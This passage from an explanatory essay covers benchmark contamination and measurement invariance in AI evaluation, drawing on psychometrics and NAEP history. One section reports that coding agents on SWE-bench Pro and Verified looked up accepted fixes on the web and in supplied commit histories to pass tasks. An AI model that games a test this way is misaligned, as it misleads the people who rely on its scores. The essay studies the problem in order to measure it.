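A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, lost 14.4 points, but it was tested on 300 tasks that the researchers had chosen for strong signs of recall. Changing the names caused most of the loss, while rewording the issue made little or no difference.

These losses are far smaller than one might expect from the recall figures. If GPT-5.4-mini could solve 35.6% of the tasks by skill and passed every task it recalled anything about, the exposure formula would put its score at about 77%. Counting only the 18% of tasks for which it recalled the fix or tests gives 47%, almost exactly its actual score. For the other two models in the table, the same method comes within about three points of the actual score. The close fit may be partly luck, because 18% is a minimum and disguising the tasks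 does more than block memory.

Unfamiliar names make a project harder to explore. On one Django task, an agent needed 37 actions in the original project and 217 in the disguised one to arrive at the same fix. To check whether the disguise simply made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks newer than the model. It solved 17.3% of them both with and without the disguise. That is reassuring, but 17.3% is only 19 tasks. On Verified, the disguise reduced the model's successes by about a quarter. A similar drop here would be fewer than five tasks, which chance variation could easily hide.

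Those 110 tasks came from the March 2026 edition of a coding test that is regularly updated with new tasks from GitHub. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes the software that collects them and reports that some models' scores on Verified may be inflated compared with their scores on newly collected tasks. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on Verified, 35.6% on Verified with the projects disguised, and 17.3% on the new tasks. The disguise accounts for about 11 points of the 29.5-point fall. The remaining 18 or so probably come mostly from harder tasks, though memorization may still have raised the disguised score.

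### Answers found during the test

An agent with a command line and internet access can look up a fix instead of remembering it. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an article by Jain for Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer 2.5, reports that some agents did this routinely on SWE-bench Pro. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. In 57% of them, the agent had found the accepted change or the repaired file on the web. In 9%, it had found the future commit containing the fix by searching the project history supplied with the task.

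Cursor then deleted the history before each attempt and blocked the internet except for sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score on Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than one point. The same pattern appears on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages.

| Model, maximum effort | Open access | Sealed |
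|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |

From the oldest model to the newest, scores rose by 14.8 points with open access but by 6.0 in the sealed version, so about 60% of the apparent progress disappeared. This is the growing-exposure case from the first table, and the clearest evidence that contamination can distort a coding trend's slope as well as its level.

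Looking up answers, like remembering them, inflates a score by less than the share of tasks where it happens. The auditor judged that 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on Pro used a retrieved fix, or about 55% of all tasks. Sealing the environment lowered the score by only 14 points, so the model could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix.

The sealed scores may be slightly too low for ordinary work, because blocking the web also removes documentation that programmers use legitimately. Results also depend on the prompt, because agents searched for fixes more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. Scores generally dropped less for GPT models than for the newest Claude models. Cursor promotes its own private benchmark, so it has an interest in the result, but its model had the largest drop on Pro.

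The maintainers of SWE-bench have since removed future commits from the environments they supply, but agents can still look for the fixes elsewhere. The AI company Poolside reports in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that after it cleaned up the local copies, agents began looking for the fixes on GitHub. In one Verified task, an agent tried to download part of Django's history and search it for the relevant change, though the command failed. Blocking GitHub was harder than Poolside had expected.

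Copying from commit histories also led Artificial Analysis to replace SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index. The Decoder reports that the switch raised GPT-5.5's score in OpenAI's Codex tool from 65 to 76 points, putting it ahead of Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. DeepSWE's different tasks may explain part of the change.

### Practice on the same kind of task

Sealed environments and new items do not remove the advantage a model gets from practising on thousands of similar tasks. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied this with GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They compared 56 base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions), split into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. Around that time, developers had begun to report adding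 question-and-answer data to their training or choosing data by its effect on benchmark scores.

Newer models often use more computing power, so the researchers adjusted for it with this formula:

accuracy = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the computing power used in training, r is the score from guessing, and c is the value of log C at which models begin to beat guessing. Above that value, accuracy rises at rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal computing power. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

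The researchers then gave every model the same extra training and tested it again. The training used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and θ shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. On GSM8K, models moved an average of 7.7 places in the ranking. The apparent progress since November 2023 in the best score for a given amount of computing power shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

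Two further experiments suggest that practice, rather than memorised answers, produced most of the newer models' lead. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the extra training only to older models, those models gained a similar lead over models without it. The researchers also used ARC and HellaSwag, which usually test which answer a model finds the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead in that format but a large one when the same questions were multiple choice, although memorised answers should have helped in both formats.

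Equal training shows that the older models could catch up on these tasks with a little extra training, not that they were just as good when released. Anyone who uses a model as released still benefits from the practice it has had. The method also needs suitable training data and a model that outsiders can train, which rules out many leading systems. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, recommend it as a default step in testing where possible.

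These results concern knowledge questions and arithmetic, but developers can train coding models for a test in the same way. The pipeline behind *SWE-rebench* also produced a public set of more than 21,000 training tasks in much the same form as SWE-bench's. A model trained on them may do better on next month's tasks too, so a refreshed test would record real improvement at fixing reported bugs in Python projects. Developers would need a different test to find out whether the model has also improved at designing a new program or working in an unfamiliar language.

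## Tests of whether the same score still means the same ability

Suppose a benchmark has two equally hard halves, one long available on the web and the other private. Old models pass 60% of the items in each half. New models pass 80% of the public items and 40% of the private ones. Both groups score 60% overall, so the trend line is flat. But the new models do much worse on the items they can't have seen, so if those items are sound, the new models are less able than the old ones despite having the same overall score.

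Measurement invariance is the condition that rules this out. It requires systems of equal ability to have equal chances on each item, whatever their group or date:

P(X_i = 1 | θ, g) = P(X_i = 1 | θ)

Here X_i is 1 if a system passes item i, θ is its ability, g is its group (such as its year of release), and the vertical bar means "given". The equation has to hold for every item, ability and group. It can still hold when new models pass more items because they have more ability. It fails only if a new model and an old model with the same ability have different chances of passing an item. Psychologists call this difference differential item functioning (DIF).

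### Matching models before comparing items

An odds ratio compares new and old models' odds of passing an item. In the example, the odds of passing a published item are 0.8/0.2 = 4 for new models and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for old ones, so the odds ratio is 4/1.5, or about 2.7. For a private item, the ratio is 0.67/1.5, or about 0.44. School testing agencies commonly treat a ratio above about 1.9 as large.

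Both figures come from comparing models with the same total score, which measures ability poorly if half of the items have leaked. If the private items are sound, a new model should be matched with an old model that passes 40% of them. Since the halves are equally hard, that old model also passes about 40% of the published items, and the odds ratio for the published items becomes 4/0.67 = 6. Matching on the total score had split this one large distortion between the two halves.

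The same numbers could also arise if the published items are sound and something has made the private ones harder for new models, such as a grader that rejects their style of answer. Telling these explanations apart requires outside evidence about which items are sound.

Real data include models at many levels, and the Mantel-Haenszel test does the matching at each of them. The researcher sorts models into bands by total score, counts the passes and failures on one item in each band, and combines the bands:

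odds ratio = Σ(new passes × old failures / N) ÷ Σ(old passes × new failures / N)

N is the number of models in a band, and Σ means the sum over the bands. The table gives invented results for 80 models on one published item.

| Total score | Old models: passed, failed | New models: passed, failed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 40% | 8, 12 | 6, 4 | 2.25 |
| About 60% | 6, 4 | 8, 2 | 2.67 |
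| About 80% | 8, 2 | 18, 2 | 2.25 |

If we ignore the bands, new models pass 32 times out of 40 and old models 22 times, an odds ratio of 3.3. Part of that gap exists because more of the new models are in the top band. The odds ratio combined across bands is 2.4, which is the advantage that total scores don't explain. If only the total mattered, we would expect about 29 passes from the new models instead of 32. Chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in five, so even 80 models are too few to show that this item favors new models over old ones with the same total score.

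The test also works best when the odds ratio is about the same at every level of ability, but leaked answers help weak models more. If models recall the answer to an item half the time, the exposure formula from the section on contamination gives an odds ratio of 6 for a model that would otherwise pass 20% of the time and only 2.1 for one that would pass 90% of the time. Logistic regression, which predicts success from total score and group together, can include a term for this pattern.

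Sound items can also look faulty when one group is much more able than the other. A report from the testing organisation ACT cites a 1990 theoretical result by Rebecca Zwick that if researchers match groups on a total score that excludes the item they are studying, the analysis will show apparent DIF in favour of the abler group even when every item is sound. New models are nearly always the abler group, so a naive comparison could make progress look like contamination.

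One remedy for a distorted total is to remove the flagged items, recalculate the total and test again until the same items are flagged each time. Briggs teaches this procedure, called purification, as part of one of the methods in *Differential Item Functioning*. It works well when a few items are faulty, but half the items in the example are faulty, so it could just as easily discard the sound half. Briggs also stresses that DIF is necessary but not sufficient for bias. New models may do unusually well on geometry items because their developers taught them geometry, which would be a real gain in part of the ability.

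### Rising IQ scores

Average scores on intelligence tests rose in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, checked whether the scores of earlier and later generations meant the same thing. They had original Dutch data from three tests:

- the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, for 1967 and 1999
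- the Differential Aptitude Test, for 1984 and 1995
- the RAKIT, a test for children, for 1982 and 1993

They also reanalysed published results from Estonia and Denmark.

Each test consists of several subtests, and the method, multigroup confirmatory factor analysis, describes the score on each one by an equation:

subtest score = ν + λη + error

The person's underlying ability is η, and λ is how many points the expected score rises for each unit of ability. The intercept, ν, is the expected score of someone whose ability is zero on the chosen scale. If ν and λ are the same for both generations, a rise in the average score must come from a rise in average η.

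Suppose λ is 3 and the average on a subtest rises by 2.1 points. If ν is unchanged, ability has risen by 0.7 units. But if ν rose by 1.5 points, ability accounts for only the other 0.6 points and has risen by 0.2 units. People might gain those 1.5 points by getting used to a type of puzzle or by learning to guess when unsure.

Wicherts and colleagues found that invariance between the generations did not hold. Some subtests had a uniform bias, meaning that the scores of people of equal ability from different generations differed by the same amount at every level of ability. The rise in total scores therefore did not measure how much intelligence had risen.

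A comparison can still use the parts of the test that kept their meaning, so this does not show that intelligence stood still. *An item-level examination of the Flynn effect on the National Intelligence Test* (Must, 2013) compared 890 Estonian students from 1934 with 913 from 2006, using only the items that worked the same way in both years to put the two groups on one scale. Ability had risen on every subtest but one. The gains ranged from 3.6 to 15.75 IQ points, so no single figure describes the rise well.

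When an AI benchmark fails a test of invariance, its old trend line can't be trusted as a measure of growth, but the failure doesn't show how much growth there was. Researchers need enough unaffected items to find out.

### Audit tests in schools

School examiners, who often had to work with total scores, developed a check for score inflation that doesn't need item results. Score inflation is the part of a gain that does not reflect better knowledge of the subject. It can arise when a state rewards or punishes schools according to their scores, because teachers then have a reason to prepare pupils for that particular test. The check compares gains on that test with gains on an audit test, which is a second test of the same subject on which much less depends. Pupils who have learned more mathematics should improve on both tests, so a gain mainly on the first suggests that they have learned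 the habits of that test.

The classic case is Kentucky, whose school reform introduced an exam called KIRIS in the early 1990s and held schools accountable for the results. *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reported that scores had risen in every subject in elementary, middle and high schools, most in reading and mathematics. *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, a 1998 RAND study by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined how much of these large gains came from better learning and how much from score inflation. It checked the gains mainly against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to a sample of pupils in each state.

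Kentucky's scores on other tests improved much less than its KIRIS scores. According to the Hoover Institution's *Learning from Kentucky's Failed Accountability System*, the state's scores on the ACT college admissions test stayed flat through the 1990s, and its NAEP scores rose slightly in most categories but by less than in other states. The report's author was critical of the reform, as the title shows, and the ACT is an imperfect check because mostly college-bound pupils take it. But teachers surveyed by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* also attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills.

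An audit test can drift too. Kentucky's average in NAEP fourth-grade reading rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, a statistically significant gain of 5.9 points (standard error 2.1). But Wise pointed out that the share of pupils excluded from the average because of disabilities or limited English had grown from 3.9% to 8.9%. If the additional excluded pupils would have scored 40 points below the average, including them would have lowered the 1998 figure by about 2 points and reduced the gain to 3.8 points, which is not statistically significant. Wise used these pupils' results on KIRIS, the test that NAEP was being used to check, to estimate what they would have scored on NAEP.

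Critics considered the evidence for score inflation thin. *Source of Lake Wobegon* objected that much of it came from one study in an unnamed school district with unnamed tests. That objection is much weaker now that researchers have compared state tests with NAEP across the country. The most thorough comparison, *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), covers 2009 to 2024, excluding the period around the pandemic. It uses more than 600 pairs of two-year trends, each pair for one state, subject and grade.

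On average, scores rose faster on the state tests than on NAEP, by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Earlier studies had put the difference at 0.08, both for 26 states from 2003 to 2005 and for four states in the 1990s. A difference of 0.05 would add up to a quarter of a standard deviation over ten years if a state kept the same test. This error affects the slope of the trend, but it is steady, so forecasters could subtract it.

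The difference may not all be inflation. State tests follow the state's own curriculum, so pupils may have made real progress on topics that NAEP covers less. The comparison shows how far the two trends diverge, but explaining why requires other evidence.

Audits also need a lot of data. NAEP tests about 1,750 pupils per state, subject and grade, and Reardon and colleagues estimated that only about half of the variation among states in its two-year trends was real, with the rest due to sampling error. A gap between NAEP and one state's own test is therefore weak evidence of inflation in that state, but the average gap over hundreds of trends is strong evidence that scores on state tests generally rise too fast.

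A state may change its test without making this obvious, which breaks the trend. The researchers searched old documents for such changes wherever the two trends differed by more than 0.15 standard deviations. Because people who expect to find a fault may search harder, the researchers also included cases that differed by less than 0.05 and examined every case without knowing which group it belonged to. All the changes they found were in the group with large differences. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had no such comparison group.

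### Audit tests for AI

A popular AI benchmark resembles a high-stakes exam, since companies advertise their scores and tune their models to raise them. NCME's *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook for test specialists, endorses a warning by Koretz and Laura Hamilton that evidence that a test is valid when stakes are low is not enough to justify using it to hold schools accountable. The same caution applies to evidence that benchmark makers gather before release, when no developer has yet trained a model with the test in mind.

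Some audit tests, such as ImageNetV2 and GSM1k, copy the original benchmark as closely as possible. This makes a gap between the two scores easy to interpret, but the copy has the same blind spots as the original. A less similar audit catches more kinds of inflation, but a gap may then only mean that the two tests measure different abilities. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rank in a different order on SWE-bench Pro than on DeepSWE, which could be due to inflated scores or to a difference in the abilities tested.

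It is also hard to choose a unit for comparing gains. Examiners use standard deviations of pupils' scores, but there is no comparable population of AI models, so the spread of scores depends on which models someone chose to test. Percentage points can mislead. If one model scores 45% on a benchmark and 5% on a harder audit, and its successor scores 75% and 17%, the gains are 30 and 12 points, which looks like heavy inflation on the benchmark. In log-odds, the gains are 1.30 and 1.36, which suggests no inflation.

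An audit test also stops being low-stakes once developers have reason to care about their scores on it. DeepSWE has replaced Pro in Artificial Analysis's coding index, so companies now have the same incentive to tune for DeepSWE as they had for Pro.

### Item results for AI models

Audits and item comparisons can be combined. *Using IRT DIF Methods to Evaluate the Validity of Score Gains* (Koretz and McCaffrey, 2005) compared NAEP mathematics items from 1990 and 2000 in five states with high gains and five with low gains, to judge whether gains on a school test were real. It contrasted matching pupils by score with matching them by a set of reference items, the choice that changed the odds ratio from 2.7 to 6 in the opening example. If coaching had raised the scores, the gains should be concentrated in items that are easy to coach.

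AI researchers can apply the same methods if they know which items each model passed. They usually don't, because developers publish total scores and discard the rest. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that anyone who reports a benchmark result should release the items, the testing conditions, the model's answers and the score on each item in a standard format. The newer models it plots score clearly higher on MMLU-Pro than older models did on MMLU, although MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder. Better models, saturation or contamination could explain this, and researchers can't tell which from the totals alone.

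The paper introduces OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million answers by 444 models to over 160,000 items, to show that such releases are feasible. Other studies have used results on individual items to estimate how difficult the items are, how well they separate strong models from weak ones, and whether a benchmark measures a single ability. But each group has had to assemble its own data, which makes the results hard to compare or repeat.

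Fitted item models are good at finding broken items. A sound item has positive discrimination, meaning that stronger models pass it more often. If weaker models do better on an item, its answer key may be wrong. Items whose errors strong models have learned to reproduce, such as some of ImageNet's wrongly labelled pictures, are much harder to find because their discrimination is still positive.

Finding items that have changed their meaning is harder, partly because it requires many models. We need about 85 old models and 85 new ones, all of roughly equal ability, to have an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2.7 on a single item. OpenEval has between 11 and 252 models per dataset, and few would be that closely matched in ability. Testing 500 items whose meaning hasn't changed, one at a time, would also flag about 25 of them by chance at the usual 5% level.

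Testing groups of items avoids much of this problem. Suppose one old and one new model each take 250 published and 250 private items and get the scores in the opening example. The odds ratio of 6 between the halves is then more than six standard errors from no difference, which is very strong evidence about that pair of models. But researchers have to choose the groups before they see the results, and they still can't tell which individual items leaked.

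The number of models is also misleading because their results are not independent. Developers fine-tune hundreds of models from a few base models and train many others on overlapping web text. If 50 models come from five families of ten, and the correlation within each family is 0.5, they provide about as much information as nine unrelated models. If one family learned the same leaked answers, its results could look like ten separate confirmations of a real gain.

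Companies also worry that publishing items will contaminate them. The paper describes this risk as manageable compared with that of basing decisions on poorly validated scores. For the tests described here, companies could instead publish a list of passes and failures under code numbers, with the date each item became public. This is enough for a Mantel-Haenszel test and reveals no answers, but it doesn't let outsiders read an item to find out why it produces odd results.

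Without results for individual items, researchers can still measure other useful properties of a benchmark. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rates 158 benchmarks using total scores from the technical reports of 117 models. Its index combines how well a benchmark separates models, how much room it leaves for higher scores, and how many capable models report results on it. Humanity's Last Exam ranks first and GSM8K ranks 140th. But the index cannot distinguish the old and new models in the opening example, since both score 60%. Contamination can improve a benchmark's rating for separating models, because it can widen the gap in scores between models that have memorised answers and those that haven't. The index also combines editions of LiveCodeBench on the assumption that they are equally difficult, which is the kind of assumption a test of invariance would check.

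### The best score at a given computing power

A different approach leaves the items aside and asks whether models trained with the same computing power now get higher scores. *Prescriptive Scaling*, in which Zhang and colleagues also tested for contamination on AIME 2025, does this for six benchmarks. The study used about 5,000 existing results and more than 2,000 new ones, all for models with open weights in its main comparison, and ran the new tests with the same software as the old. For each benchmark it estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of computing power:

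q(z) = y₀ + L/(1 + exp(−(a + βz)))

Here z is the logarithm of the amount of computation used to train the base model. The curve starts near y₀, rises with computation and levels off at y₀ + L. The parameters a and β set where it rises and how steeply. At 10²⁴ operations, the curve gives 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark.

The researchers sorted the models on a public leaderboard into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted the curve to models from one period and counted how many from the next fell on or below it. If nothing had changed, 98% should have done so. The share stayed within two percentage points of 98% for four benchmarks, which cover knowledge and several kinds of reasoning. More newer models than expected were above the curve on MATH, especially in the earliest comparison,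 and to a lesser extent on IFEval.

The two-point margin is fairly loose. If the share of models on or below the curve falls from 98% to 96%, twice as many models as expected have scored above it. And since the share can't exceed 100%, a fall in the best scores could never raise it by more than two points. A second measure, which accounts for how far models are from the curve, was also stable for the four benchmarks, so the conclusion doesn't rest on the share alone.

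This stability need not conflict with the advantage that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found for newer base models on MMLU. Their dividing date, November 2023, falls inside the first of the four periods, so developers may have made most of the change before the comparison began.

The rise on MATH has several possible causes. Base models score far below the curve on MATH and IFEval but close to it on MMLU-Pro, so the training that developers add afterwards makes a large difference on the first two. Improvements in that later training would therefore raise the curve on those two benchmarks, which are the ones where it moved. Practice on similar problems would also raise it there, and leaked answers might too. Researchers can use a shift in the curve to decide where to look, and a stable curve is some evidence against sudden inflation, but neither shows whether a score still means the same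 ability.

### When every item drifts together

Item comparisons can't detect a shift that affects every item equally, however much data researchers collect. Suppose every item becomes one unit easier for new models. In the item response formula, the chance of passing depends on ability and difficulty only through the difference θ − b, so the new models will produce the same results as if their ability had risen by one unit instead. Every matched odds ratio will be 1, the test will show no DIF, and the whole distortion will appear as progress. Researchers therefore need some items, or another test, that they have independent reasons to trust.

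| What has changed | Item comparison | Audit test | Best score at equal computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some items leaked | Detects it, given enough models or known groups of items | Detects it if the audit items did not leak | Rises, cause unclear |
| All items became equally easier | Finds nothing | Detects it if the audit is unaffected | Rises, cause unclear |
| Models practised the test's format | Finds little if all items share the format | Detects it only if the audit uses another format | Rises, cause unclear |
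| Ability grew | Finds nothing if it grew evenly | Rises too | Rises only if models use computing power better |

Real leaks seldom affect all items so evenly. Suppose new models recall the answer to any item 20% of the time. On an easy item that they would otherwise pass 80% of the time, their pass rate rises to 84%, which multiplies the odds of passing by 1.3. On a hard item, it rises from 10% to 28%, which multiplies the odds by 3.5. The new models will therefore do unexpectedly well on hard items compared with old models that have the same total score. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on SWE-bench Verified look like this, since it did as well on long tasks as on short ones. But the same pattern could appear if its developers had concentrated on long tasks, and telling the two explanations apart would require a fresh set of long tasks.

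## Ways to join old and new tests on one scale

Suppose a model passes 90% of short tasks and 30% of long ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, it scores 60%. If the test's makers raise the share of long tasks to 70%, the same model scores 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 30% = 48%. The trend line drops by 12 points even though the model's ability hasn't changed. The same revision can hide progress. A successor that passes 95% of short tasks and 45% of long ones would have scored 70% on the old mix, but it scores 60% on the new one, the same as its predecessor scored before the revision.

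Anyone who has separate results for short and long tasks can undo a change in their weighting by applying the same weights to every year. Reweighting isn't enough when the makers replace the tasks, as they eventually must if a test saturates or its answers leak. They then need to link the old and new tests, which means placing their scores on one scale.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

NAEP, the US survey of pupils' achievement, ran into this problem early. It first reported the percentage of pupils who answered each question correctly, and later the averages for groups of questions. But it published many of the questions after each round and had to write new ones. Haertel (2016) explains in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* that this made the averages hard to compare, because each year's average covered a different set of questions. The Educational Testing Service took over as contractor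 in 1983 and introduced scales based on item response models, partly to solve this problem.

The 1986 reading results then showed a steep fall since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds. NAEP's director did not believe it, arguing that everyone would have noticed so large a decline (Rothman, 1988, *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*). The 13-year-olds' reading scores and the results in other subjects looked normal, and neither test publishers nor state officials had seen a similar fall. NAEP held back the results while it looked for a cause. One suggestion was that pupils had taken the test on the day the space shuttle Challenger exploded.

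In the first inquiry, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out that changes to the assessment had caused the fall in scores. Pupils in 1984 and 1986 had taken different versions, so the researchers could not separate the effect of those changes from a difference between the pupils using the existing data.

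Rothman (1988) reports in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* that an outside panel also blamed the decline on changes to the test. In 1986 pupils had taken it 22 days earlier in the year and answered more questions about their background, which may have hurt weaker readers most. But one panel member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, thought the decline was real and suggested that schools' move away from phonics had harmed low-achieving 9-year-olds. The panel's chairman replied that curricula don't change that fast.

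In a 1988 experiment, NAEP collected the missing data by giving both the 1984 and the 1986 versions to samples of pupils. If similar groups of pupils get different results on two versions taken at the same time, the versions must be responsible. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) published the analysis in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. According to Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, they concluded that the steep fall probably arose because NAEP had asked the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986.

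The experiment did not explain everything, because reading ability still seemed to have dipped slightly between 1984 and 1986 at all three ages before returning to its earlier level by 1988. A lasting effect of new teaching methods would not easily explain such a quick recovery, but the researchers admitted they did not fully understand the results. Zwick (1992) later attributed the drop only "in part" to the order and context of the questions in *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends*.

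The 1990 report ended with a rule: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The rule covers more than the wording of the questions, since NAEP had reused old questions and still got a false trend. An AI benchmark can also show a false trend if its items stay fixed while the scaffold or time limit changes.

No test can follow this rule forever, because some of its content becomes obsolete. In 1970, NAEP's mathematics objectives for 17-year-olds included calculating with a slide rule. NAEP responded by running two assessments, a main one that changes with the curriculum and a "long-term trend" one that keeps the old content. When it updated the long-term trend assessment's procedures in 2004, it ran the old and new versions side by side. NAEP reports that in each subject about 14,000 pupils took the old version and at least 22,000 took the new one. The results differed by only a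 few points.

### Shared items and shared test-takers

There are two basic ways to link tests. Suppose an old test was taken by models from 2024 and a new test by models from 2026, and the tests share three items. Researchers fit the item response formula to each test separately, using the same discrimination for every item. Each fit produces a scale with its own arbitrary zero, as Elo ratings have.

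| Shared item | Difficulty, old scale | Difficulty, new scale | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The average gap is 1.0, so the researchers add 1.0 to every value on the new scale. A 2026 model's ability of 1.2 on the new scale becomes 2.2 on the old one, which is 0.7 higher than a 2024 model's 1.5.

This assumes that the shared items are equally hard for old and new models of the same ability. Suppose the answer to item 3 has leaked and the item now looks 1.5 units easier than it should. Its gap grows to 2.6 and the average gap to 1.5. Every 2026 model is then placed half a unit too high on the scale, including any that never saw the leaked answer.

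Researchers can also link two tests through shared test-takers, by running the same models on both. The tests need not share any items. If those models average 1.4 on the old scale and 0.4 on the new one, the gap is again 1.0. This method assumes that each model has the same ability on both tests. An archived model doesn't learn between tests, as a pupil might, but a better scaffold on one test would raise its ability in the same way. The tests must also measure the same ability. If the shared models are unusually good at programming and the new test contains more of it, the test will seem easier than it is, and the link will underrate all the other models that take it.

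NCME's handbook lists a related design in which two randomly equivalent groups each take one of the two tests. The design suits school surveys, which can draw pupils at random, but it doesn't suit AI models. NAEP combined it with shared items in 2017, when it moved from paper to digital tests. According to NCES, the federal statistics agency that runs NAEP, shared items linked that year's paper test to earlier ones, and equivalent groups of pupils linked the paper test to the digital one.

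Examiners use the word "equating" only for the strongest links, which let them treat scores on two tests as interchangeable. According to *Coming to Terms*, this requires equivalent content, format, purpose, administration, difficulty and populations. Links between less similar tests can be too unstable for anything but rough approximations. CRESST (1994), a research centre on testing, reports that Robert Linn and Vonda Kiplinger found this when they tried to link states' mathematics tests to NAEP with data from 1990 and 1992. Most AI benchmarks differ from one another at least as much as those tests did.

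### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The best-known attempt to link AI benchmarks is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from 41 of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which relies on shared test-takers. Its central formula is the item response formula with a whole benchmark in place of a single item:

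score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The slope, α_b, corresponds to an item's discrimination. It is small for a benchmark whose tasks range from very easy to very hard, because scores on it rise slowly as capability grows. As with single items, a score of 50% means capability equals difficulty.

To see how overlapping results connect old and new benchmarks, take two benchmarks that both have a slope of 2:

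- Model X scores 50% on the old benchmark, which has a difficulty of 1, so X has a capability of 1.
- Model Y scores 88% on the old benchmark, which gives it a capability of 2. It scores 27% on the new one, which must therefore have a difficulty of 2.5.
- Model Z takes only the new benchmark and scores 73%, so it has a capability of 3.

X and Z have no test in common, but each shares one with Y. The result depends heavily on the slope. If the new benchmark had a slope of 1, the same scores would imply a difficulty of 3 for the benchmark and a capability of 4 for Z, doubling Z's lead over Y. One shared model isn't enough to estimate both the difficulty and the slope, so the method needs several shared models with different capability levels.

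Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on fewer than four benchmarks. They then estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared errors, with a small penalty on extreme values. The fit doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily over time.

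To fix the scale, the paper gave WinoGrande, an older language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In the paper, these models are 0.68 or 0.84 units apart, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so one unit in the paper equals roughly 24 to 29 points on the index.

Epoch AI fits all the data together, so adding a new benchmark can slightly change the values of old models that nobody has retested. The newest benchmarks are also the hardest to place because few models do well on them, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which measures capability to track the price of AI services, instead fits a set of well-covered anchor benchmarks first and then holds them fixed. New benchmarks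 with few results therefore can't change the scale that connects earlier and later models.

### How well the index predicts other results

Ho and colleagues found that the index's ranking of models broadly matched users' experience, which is a weak test. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation in scores on average, though it had been fitted to data that included these scores.

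A stricter check used METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to complete tasks that the model is predicted to complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. The researchers fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models, then tested it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. FrontierMath reached 97%, but on only about ten models.

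The comparison with single benchmarks is good evidence that combining them helps. The 85% figure is less impressive than it looks, because newer models do better on almost everything, and any two measures that rise over time will correlate. A more informative test would be whether the index predicts which of two models released in the same month has the longer time horizon.

Ho and colleagues also checked how well a forecast made in September 2024 would have done if it had extended the trend in record-setting models. It would have been slightly too low, probably because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared soon afterwards.

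### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The steps are equal only under the S-shaped curve used in the formula, and other curves are possible. For example, 1 − exp(−exp(x)) approaches 100% more abruptly than it leaves zero. The table shows the rise in capability that each curve implies for the same score gains on one benchmark with a slope of 1.

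| Gain in score | Formula used in the ECI | Alternative curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 50% to 73% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 73% to 88% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
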